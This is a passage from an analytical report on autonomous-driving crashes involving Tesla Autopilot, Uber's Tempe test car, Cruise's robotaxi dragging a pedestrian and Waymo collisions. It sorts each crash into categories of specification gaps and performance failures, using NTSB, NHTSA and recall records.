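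Tesla's version 8 software, released in September 2016, shortened the time before the first reminder to hold the wheel. Above 45 mph, the reminder came after two minutes without hands on the wheel, or three if the car was following another vehicle. Drivers who got repeated warnings temporarily lost the use of Autosteer. The timing of the reminders also depended on the type of road, but drivers could still turn on Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough.

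### A missing situation or an unenforced limit?

The Model S crash is best explained by a limit that was known but not enforced, which is essentially how the NTSB saw it. The industry had tested for crossing vehicles years earlier and set them aside as too difficult, and BMW told owners in its manual that its cruise control did not slow down for cross traffic, so crossing trucks were not a missing situation. The crash also doesn't fit well as a performance failure, because the car would still have hit the trailer if every part had worked exactly as its designers intended.

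This label is difficult to apply because Tesla had not stated the limit clearly. Its manual described Autosteer as being for "highways and limited-access roads" in one passage and for highways where ramps limit access in another. Hart pointed out that US-27A is arguably a highway. Tesla told NHTSA that it had designed Autosteer for highways with a center divider and clear lane markings, which describes the road at Williston fairly well. The car's software also classed US-27A as a "preferred" road. None of these descriptions mentions crossing vehicles. NHTSA found Tesla's manual less specific about such limitations than BMW's.

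If the intended domain was any divided highway, then trucks crossing at gaps in the median were a normal part of it. In that case the failure is better described as a missing response, because Tesla's design relied on the driver alone to handle a foreseeable event. All driver assistance specifies the driver as a response, but this works as a specification only if the design gives some assurance that the driver is watching. At Williston, the system stayed on even though it detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes.

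On the public evidence, "unenforced limit" seems the better label for the Williston crash, but "missing response" is a serious alternative. Knowing how Tesla internally defined the operational design domain in 2016 would settle which is right.

### Delray Beach, March 2019

NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a crash much like the one at Williston. Before dawn on March 1, 2019, a Model 3 was traveling south on US 441 in Delray Beach at 69 mph. A truck leaving a farm's driveway on the right slowed at the stop sign without stopping and crossed in front of the car at about 11 mph to reach the northbound lanes. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, lost its roof and coasted for about 1,680 feet. The driver had not braked or steered away. According to preliminary data that Levin (2019) reported, the car was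 going about 68 mph at impact, so it had not braked appreciably on its own either.

The driver had less time than the driver at Williston. If about 45 feet of the truck had passed the car's path by the time of impact, as in the earlier crash, its front bumper crossed that path roughly three seconds before impact. At 69 mph, the car was then nearly 90 meters away and needed about 80 to stop at the braking rate used above. A driver who waited to brake until the truck was in the lane would have had almost no margin. An attentive human could have braked sooner by noticing that the truck was not going to stop at the sign.

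By the 2019 crash, a crossing trailer could no longer be classified as unforeseen, even if it could in 2016. Both federal agencies had publicly reported that Autopilot could not handle crossing traffic, and the NTSB had asked Tesla to restrict where it could be used. Tesla had also replaced Mobileye's camera system with its own, so the problem was not limited to one supplier's training images.

The driver had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before the collision, according to Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for just under eight seconds. Under the 2016 schedule, the first reminder was almost two minutes away, so stricter reminders of that sort could not have prevented this crash. A system that refused to engage on a road with driveways would at least have left him steering.

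Eight seconds of inattention is weak evidence of the "overreliance on automation" that the NTSB again blamed for it, since people look away for that long without any automation. The finding about design is better supported. In the Williston case the agency had criticized a design that permitted misuse, and this time it named "the company's failure to limit the use of the system" as a contributing cause. It also blamed NHTSA for not developing a way to verify such limits. Delray Beach is therefore a clearer case of an unenforced limit than Williston was.

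### The recall and what followed

NHTSA opened another inquiry into Autopilot in August 2021, Teslarati reported, after a series of collisions with emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. This time the agency studied the driver and the software together.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in those collisions. For 109 crashes, the agency could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. Many of these drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks before they crashed.

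Seven years after Williston, one of the crashes repeated the Florida pattern of an inattentive driver hitting a trailer on a road with cross traffic. In July 2023, a 2023 Model Y was traveling at highway speed on a rural road in Warrenton, Virginia, when it hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer, and someone died. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash.

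The agency now largely agreed with the NTSB. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with few limits on the system's use. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the agency's finding of a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Tesla maintained that it warns customers to pay attention, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*.

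By then Tesla had filed recall 23V-838, dated December 12, 2023, which covered about two million cars, including every model with any version of Autopilot. In the recall report, Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse." The remedy, as Teslarati quoted it, was a software update that more closely checks drivers who use Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approach traffic controls, and eventually suspends those who repeatedly fail to supervise. The update still lets drivers use the system on unsuitable roads, although the NTSB had been asking since 2017 for it to be kept off them.

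Four months later, NHTSA began to doubt the remedy. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and cites concerns from the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. Tesla had also said that owners must opt in to part of the remedy and that a driver could easily reverse it. The inquiry seems to have had no public outcome as of late 2026.

In April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee bent down to pick up a phone while driving a Model S with Autopilot on. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded about $243 million, $200 million of it punitive. These details come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report, which adds that the attorneys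 general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July 2026 to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive part.

No trailer was involved, but the jury weighed the same two arguments, that the driver was supposed to be watching and that the car should not have let him rely on driver assistance there. It partly accepted both. The verdict assigned responsibility for a death but did not establish what Tesla's requirements contained.

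Warrenton is the latest crash into a crossing trailer in these federal records. Recent reports about Tesla's driver assistance concern other failures. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, describes a 2024 Model Y that left an interstate in Missouri. Electrek reports that NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, fails to warn drivers when glare or fog blinds the cameras, in an inquiry covering 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. Tesla's newer software may well recognize trailers from the side, and the company can collect such views from its customers' cars. But the absence of reported collisions is weak evidence that it does, because Tesla redacts parts of its crash filings, including the one for the Missouri crash.

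Tesla can no longer say that a driver is responsible for supervising every car it makes. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no conventional steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). If a truck pulls across the road in front of one, the software has to stop the car or steer around the trailer without help from anyone inside.

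## Why did Uber's test car not brake for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk?

In March 2018, the ride-hailing company Uber was testing an automated driving system on mapped routes, with an employee at the wheel as a backup. On the night of March 18, one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. This was the first recorded death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving car.

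The design of Uber's system "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians," according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators rarely state such an omission outright. The agency also found that the software kept misidentifying Herzberg, that Uber had deliberately restricted emergency braking, and that the operator was looking at her phone, so it is not obvious how much the omission mattered.

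### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own lidar, radar, cameras and software. It was heading north at about 45 mph, the speed limit, in the right-hand through lane. Herzberg was walking from the median, on the car's left, toward its right. The car's log recorded how the system labeled her and what path it predicted she would take.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
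|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

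The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, about 350 feet away, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right. The plan could work only if she was stationary, but she was walking in that direction. By 1.2 seconds before impact, there was no longer room to steer around her, and the system detected an emergency. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel just before the car hit her at 39 mph.

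### Labels, goals and lost history

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, the record of its past positions. The software assigned the goal based on the object's label, and normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave objects labeled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and handled the object as new.

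This explains why the system could follow Herzberg for more than four seconds without noticing that she was crossing. To estimate how fast something is moving across the road, software needs its position x at two times t:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

With only one position there is no v, and the prediction defaults to "stationary." The earlier positions would have been informative. Herzberg had just entered the left lane at 3.9 seconds and was partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. The lanes are 13.6 feet wide, so her speed was roughly

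13.6 / 2.4 ≈ 5.7 feet per second,

a brisk walk. At that pace she would reach the middle of the car's lane about 1.2 seconds later, almost exactly when the car did. A straight line through a few of her earlier positions would have pointed to a collision, whatever the software took her to be.

However, keeping the history might not have been enough. Even when a label lasted long enough for a little history to build up, the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. A longer history might have outweighed the goal, but the published record doesn't show whether it would have.

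The rule about history is itself a specification gap. Its designers foresaw that labels would change but specified an inadequate response, so it counts as a missing response. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on conflicting goals in automated vehicles, makes the related criticism that the car had no robust strategy for resolving its uncertainty. The paper argues that the car could probably have slowed down safely to gain time, since there were no other cars on the road.

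### How much did the jaywalking omission matter?

The NTSB gives two slightly different accounts of the omission. In its factual section, it says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, which, read literally, means that her location affected how she was classified. In its analysis, it says the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking, and it treats the failure to identify her as a separate problem.

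The second account fits the description of the software better. It assigned no preset goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it could still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed if it kept labeling them a pedestrian. If the software had consistently labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, it probably could have predicted her path, which makes the misclassification a performance failure.

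On this account, adding a jaywalking goal for pedestrians would not have saved her, because the system never labeled her as a pedestrian. She might have been saved if the design had allowed for anyone, on foot or with a bicycle, to cross between intersections, because the "bicycle" label at 2.6 seconds before impact could then have led to the right prediction. The car was about 50 meters away at that point and needed roughly 42 to stop within the braking limits Uber had set, so the margin would have been small. Whether the Tempe crash counts as a case of a missing situation therefore depends partly on how broadly one describes the situation, which is the problem of levels discussed earlier.

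The situation was missing from the design of Uber's prediction software, but the company knew that pedestrians crossed roads outside crosswalks. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists jaywalkers among the scenarios that Uber used to train its operators, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. On the median where Herzberg began to cross, a decorative brick pattern looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk.

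### The second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or with a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the suppression began.

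If the hazard was still there afterward and braking within the limits could prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If such braking could not prevent it, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually; it would not brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarizes a simpler early account, in which Uber told investigators that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control.

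Uber's system briefly suppressed braking because the company was concerned about false alarms, the same concern that made carmakers reluctant to have their cars brake for crossing vehicles. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake when the car could no longer avoid a crash.

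Ending the suppression would have done surprisingly little on its own. Suppose that the car had started to brake at 1.2 seconds, with the jerk limit still in place. By the time of impact it would have lost about

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 meters per second,

or 8 mph, and would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 meters per second cubed that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been around 23 mph, which is much more survivable. These are rough figures that ignore any delay in the brakes.

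Czarnecki and Kuwajima give an inadequate braking level as an example of a vehicle-level insufficiency of specification, and the Tempe car fits that example. Of the five labels, unresolved priority is the closest. The design had to avoid both needless hard braking and collisions, and for one second it put avoiding needless braking above avoiding a collision. Uber knew about this conflict and resolved it by relying on the operator.

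The Volvo also had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands from the two systems.

Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and crossing angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided her in 17 of the 20, typically because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and the car was traveling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British test organization, found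 some independent support for Volvo's results when it restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before impact.

### The operator

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. In the three minutes before impact, she looked down toward it 23 times. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before.

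Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. They also estimated that such a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully as late as two seconds before impact. The second estimate is cautious, because the car was still nearly 40 meters away at that point and needed about 21 meters to stop at full braking.

Uber had made operator inattention more likely. Until the fall of 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the video, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and each uneventful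 trip probably made the next one riskier.

The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Green criticizes the agency for recognizing that this kind of job erodes vigilance and then blaming the operator. *What's my role?* (2024), which analyzes who was responsible for what, draws on an earlier study that found pressure to deliver a working product and too much reliance on the operator's attention over long periods. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

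The NTSB did not mention jaywalking in its statement of probable cause. It expected a system under development to have gaps, and it criticized Uber mainly for testing the system on public roads without enough protection against those gaps. That approach is reasonable for judging a test program but poorly suited to a driverless service.

### Which change would have saved her?

The evidence is strongest for two changes that could have prevented Herzberg's death even with every flaw in Uber's perception and prediction software still in place. An attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid her, or at least to hit her at a lower speed. Volvo's emergency braking would probably have done the same if it had been active.

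The claim that a steady "pedestrian" label would have made the car brake is inferred from the system's design, since nobody seems to have tested that change alone. Keeping her tracking history might also have worked, but the evidence for that is weaker. Adding a jaywalking goal only for pedestrians would not have been enough unless her location had also affected her label. The Tempe crash is therefore a less clear example of a missing situation than the sentence about jaywalkers suggests.

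### Uber's changes and the rerun

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second employee back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both command the brakes.

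The software now allows for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes. Uber also phased out the one-second suppression of braking, and the car now brakes hard even when that can only make a crash less severe. Some of the changes made by December had been planned before the crash, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

At the agency's request, Uber ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 meters away, 4.5 seconds before impact. The software predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and it would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, in time to prevent the crash.

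The rerun shows that the car's sensors had collected enough information to save her. It can't show which change was responsible, because the new version combined better classification with the new prediction rules and other updates. Uber had also been studying this case for months, so the rerun reveals little about how the software would handle a different person crossing a different road.

Uber also told investigators that removing the suppression had not led to more false hard braking. But its cars were then driving no faster than 25 mph, and it had introduced the suppression in cars that drove at up to 45 mph.

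## Why did a Cruise robotaxi drag a pedestrian after stopping?

By 2023, Cruise, a company largely owned by General Motors, was carrying paying passengers around San Francisco in cars with no driver, whereas Uber's car in Tempe had an employee behind the wheel. On the night of October 2, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing 5th Street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

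Cruise (2024) later released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators and the press, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Exponent's report is heavily redacted but gives detailed times and speeds. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines from both reports and added a safety engineering critique, which neither firm was asked to provide.

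### From green light to final stop

The Cruise car and a Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right-hand lane. After the light turned green, the woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Seconds from impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | About 5.5 mph |
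| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | About 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again | Rises to 7.7 mph |
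| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a second stop | Falling |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

Oncoming traffic had blocked the pedestrian's way, and she seems to have been signaling to that traffic when the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. The Nissan's driver braked only after hitting her and later fled. She was on the car's hood and then its roof for 1.7 seconds, while it swerved left and then back right.

### Could the car have avoided her?

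Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid touching the pedestrian. She landed in its lane at that moment. Koopman is right that physics allowed the car to stop, but if it waited for her to land, it had to respond instantly. The car took about half a second to start braking and covered roughly 15 feet in that time.

The robotaxi would have had far more time if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. It was then about 75 feet from where it later struck her, and it could have stopped in less than 22 feet. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted then, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure for the stopping distance.

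Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and it appears to have added 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking. The total exceeds the 2.9 seconds available, which would rule out even the quickest driver. But a braking car takes longer to cover a given distance than one that keeps its speed, so the deadline is for starting to brake:

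2.9 − 0.78 ≈ 2.1 seconds

By Exponent's figures, a few quick drivers could have stopped in time, but most could not. That is a fair defense of the car if the standard is an ordinary human, but a weak one for a machine that had both the woman and the Nissan in view the whole time.

The software had the information it needed even earlier. From 4.8 seconds before impact, its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other. This is a specification gap, and probably a case of a situation missing from the requirements.

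Cruise staff did not think the car should have anticipated this situation. After a meeting with California regulators the next day, they called the idea "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical," in messages that Koopman quotes. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case." Whether the situation was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it, as it did in Tempe. Planning for a woman to tumble over the roof of one car into the path of another sounds absurd, but a person stranded in the next lane who may suddenly come back is an ordinary hazard. Koopman points out that she might have seen the Nissan coming and run back toward the sidewalk, across the Cruise car's path. Slowing down is the right response in either case.

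Koopman also criticizes the car for speeding up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds when the woman was walking across its lane. It did so because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She was out of the lane more than two seconds before the car reached the crosswalk. Koopman calls the acceleration a potential violation of California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as needed for the person's safety, though the law's wording is open to interpretation.

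The acceleration affected the outcome. If the car had held 5.5 mph until the pedestrian was out of its lane and then sped up as it actually did, I roughly calculate that it would have been at least 40 feet farther back when she fell, with ample room to stop. Some of that margin comes from chance timing, but a slower car generally has more time to respond to whatever happens next. The public documents don't show whether Cruise required its cars to slow down for people in crosswalks, so it is unclear whether the acceleration reflected a gap in the requirements or a deliberate choice.

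The car also lost track of her. It had tracked her correctly for more than half a minute, but its tracking became intermittent within a second of the Nissan's impact, and it last recognized her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before hitting her. It braked because the space ahead was occupied, without identifying what was there. Losing track of a tumbling body is a performance failure, but Koopman objects that the software acted as though it had "forgotten" her, when a person who disappears from the sensors right after a collision is almost certainly still nearby. Uber's software had a similar weakness, because it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever her label changed.

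### From impact to pull-over

After the impact, the car followed Cruise's procedure for collisions. It first detected contact, when readings from several sources passed a threshold. It then sorted what it had hit into one of two groups, the first for motor vehicles and other large objects and the second for people outside vehicles and small objects. Anything it couldn't classify went into the second group, so the car responded as if it had hit a person, even though it had lost track of the pedestrian.

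The software then used its tracking data from just before the impact to determine which side of the car had been hit. At such close range, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent up and out toward the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

The software estimated how severe a collision was partly from where on the car it occurred. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. Because the software mistook this collision for a side impact, it instead made an "outermost lane stop," which meant pulling over to the edge of the road.

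The car was already in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane to its right, so it could have met this rule by staying where it was. But its digital map mislabeled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the location. The car pulled forward a twentieth of a second after stopping.

The software then had no representation of a person under the vehicle. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. At 3.8 seconds, her body was resisting the car's motion enough to activate traction control. Two seconds later, the left rear wheel's rotation differed so much from that of the other wheels that the car entered a "degraded state," Cruise's term for driving with a detected malfunction. That triggered the stop. The car had not detected that it was dragging someone, and Koopman notes that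 without the detected malfunction it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

### A specified response that omitted this case

Cruise had specified what its cars should do after a collision, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). The software was designed to choose a response that would minimize "safety risks and other disruption." In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would remain stationary, depending on what it had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

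The dragging was a performance failure by the test of flawless execution, because if the software had located the impact correctly, the car would have made the emergency stop its design called for and stayed still. Exponent reached much the same conclusion. It said the root cause was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact, and that the map error was a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still despite misclassifying the impact.

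But the design was also incomplete. Its rule for this kind of side impact let the car drive off without first locating the person. Someone hit by the side of a car can end up under it, so the rule could have been dangerous even when the car had correctly identified a side impact. Cruise had foreseen collisions with people but had not specified an adequate behavior for this one, so the incident also counts as a missing response.

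Cruise's system requirements seem not to have covered a person trapped under the car. On the day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve detection of pedestrians under the car or just outside its close-range field of view. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the fleet's overall safety record.

The incident therefore gets more than one label, because either a correct diagnosis or a more cautious rule would have prevented the dragging. The lack of a cautious rule seems more important. A precise diagnosis is hard to rely on right after a collision, because whatever the car has hit is likely to be too close for its sensors to detect properly. Koopman makes a similar point about maps, which will always contain some errors. If the rule had been to stay still after hitting a person until someone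 confirmed that it was safe to move, mistaking the collision for a side impact and using a mislabeled map would have done no harm.

Such a rule would probably have added little delay. Remote assistance workers in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, while it was still dragging her. According to Cruise's interview notes, one of them saw her thrown onto the hood and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either worker. A quick remote check also might not have been enough, because Cruise's incident team initially rated the crash as a minor collision.

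Unresolved priority may also explain the dragging. Koopman's second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to public criticism of its cars for blocking traffic. If so, the design may have prioritized clearing the lane over protecting an injured person. Koopman acknowledges that this is speculation, because the published parts of the investigation don't explain the choice. The blacked-out tables in Exponent's description of the collision procedure might explain it.

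### When pulling over is not the safest response

The car pulled over to try to reach a minimal risk condition, which, despite its name, need not be the state with the least risk. Koopman notes that SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the term, requires only that the stop reduce the risk of a crash. It does not require that the car compare alternatives or that the stop be safe for people outside the car.

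Cruise ranked malfunctions in five degraded states according to how well the car could still drive. In the third, the car could pull over. In the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections, and in the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane. This ranking works well for breakdowns such as a failing computer, but after a collision the right response depends much more on whether someone is lying near the car than on how well the car can drive.

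A simple comparison shows why the car should have waited. Let p be the chance that an injured person is under the car or against it, D the harm from moving in that case, and W the harm from blocking the lane while someone checks. Waiting is better when

p · D > W

Even if the probability p that moving would drag someone is only 1 in 100 after the car hits a person, waiting is better unless blocking the lane does more than a hundredth of the harm that dragging someone would do. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, a short wait is unlikely to do that much harm. On a freeway at night, a stationary car could cause another fatal crash, so the harm from waiting, W, is larger and moving to the shoulder might be right.

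Staying put is not always the safest response either. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which it caused problems, including obstruction at emergency scenes. In one case, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over because of severe weather, but some of them partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The survey attributes such failures largely to fallback designs that treat less motion as less risk.

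When the car made its final stop on 5th Street, a rear wheel was on at least one of the woman's legs, pinning her. Moving again could have injured her further, and emergency crews told the remote workers to keep the car still while they freed her. A car cannot choose well between staying still and moving unless it detects where the person is. Koopman recommends that cars not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath, is unambiguous.

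### Recall 23E-086

Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless software installations in November 2023. It said the collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should remain stationary, for example after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The remedy was a software update to that subsystem.

Cruise wrote that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on October 2, but it didn't explain how in the recall report. Cruise may have improved how the software locates an impact, which would correct a performance failure, or it may have changed the rule so that the car stays put after any collision with a person, which would fill a gap in the requirements. The remedy therefore doesn't show which problem Cruise considered the main one.

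The recall also did not address the car's acceleration toward a person in the crosswalk or its failure to account for a collision in the next lane. NHTSA had opened an investigation two weeks earlier into whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians, and that investigation included three other incidents.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total. If such collisions occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in 5 million miles is

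1 − e^(−5/100) ≈ 5 percent, at the lower rate

1 − e^(−5/10) ≈ 39 percent, at the higher rate

One crash is thus compatible with Cruise's estimate, though it fits the higher rate better. A small fleet might go through years of testing without an event this rare, but it could be expected to happen repeatedly in a large commercial fleet.

### The permit and the end of the service

The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote that the crash would never have happened without the hit-and-run driver, but called this "only part of the story." It mainly criticized Cruise's management. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees had learned that the car had dragged the woman. At meetings with regulators that day, Cruise tried to play a video of the dragging over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, and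 kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her. The firm found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the company soon halted driverless operations nationwide. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Cruise also paused production of the Origin, its purpose-built robotaxi. Vogt left, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its workforce.

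When Cruise published the two investigations, it maintained that its car had "unavoidably" struck the woman, a stronger claim than Exponent's "may not have been avoidable." In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith concludes that the company knowingly misled the public, a harsher judgment of its honesty than Quinn Emanuel's. He also criticizes the redactions, which hide even the number of cameras on the car. But he objects to summing up the incident as "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian," because that leaves out the driver who hit her and fled.

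These accounts are mostly compatible, since the lawyers examined the company's conduct and Koopman examined its engineering. Koopman's reading is more useful for the question of missing requirements. The Nissan driver's guilt explains how the woman came to be in front of the robotaxi, but not why the robotaxi moved after stopping. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. However, Koopman relied on the same redacted reports and assumed that the hidden passages do not contradict the visible ones.

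The remedy was never proven in driverless service. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise's end of operations. The agency had reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and found five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person.

Four months later, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped robotaxi operated by Zoox in San Francisco and fell next to it. The car then started to move, but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes this to software that could lose track of a person lying close to the car when the car was stationary or barely moving. Zoox updated 270 vehicles. It already had a separate system for detecting impacts and alerting remote staff, but the report mentions it only to explain why the risk did not arise at higher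 speeds.

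## Why did Waymo cars hit a towed pickup truck and a utility pole?

In Phoenix, driverless Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup truck twice in December 2023 and a utility pole in May 2024. Waymo cars also hit gates, chains and similar barriers at least 16 times over about two years. Nobody was hurt in these collisions. Waymo filed three recall reports about them and left the cause field blank in each, so readers have to infer the cause from the defect and remedy descriptions.

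### A truck that did not move where it pointed

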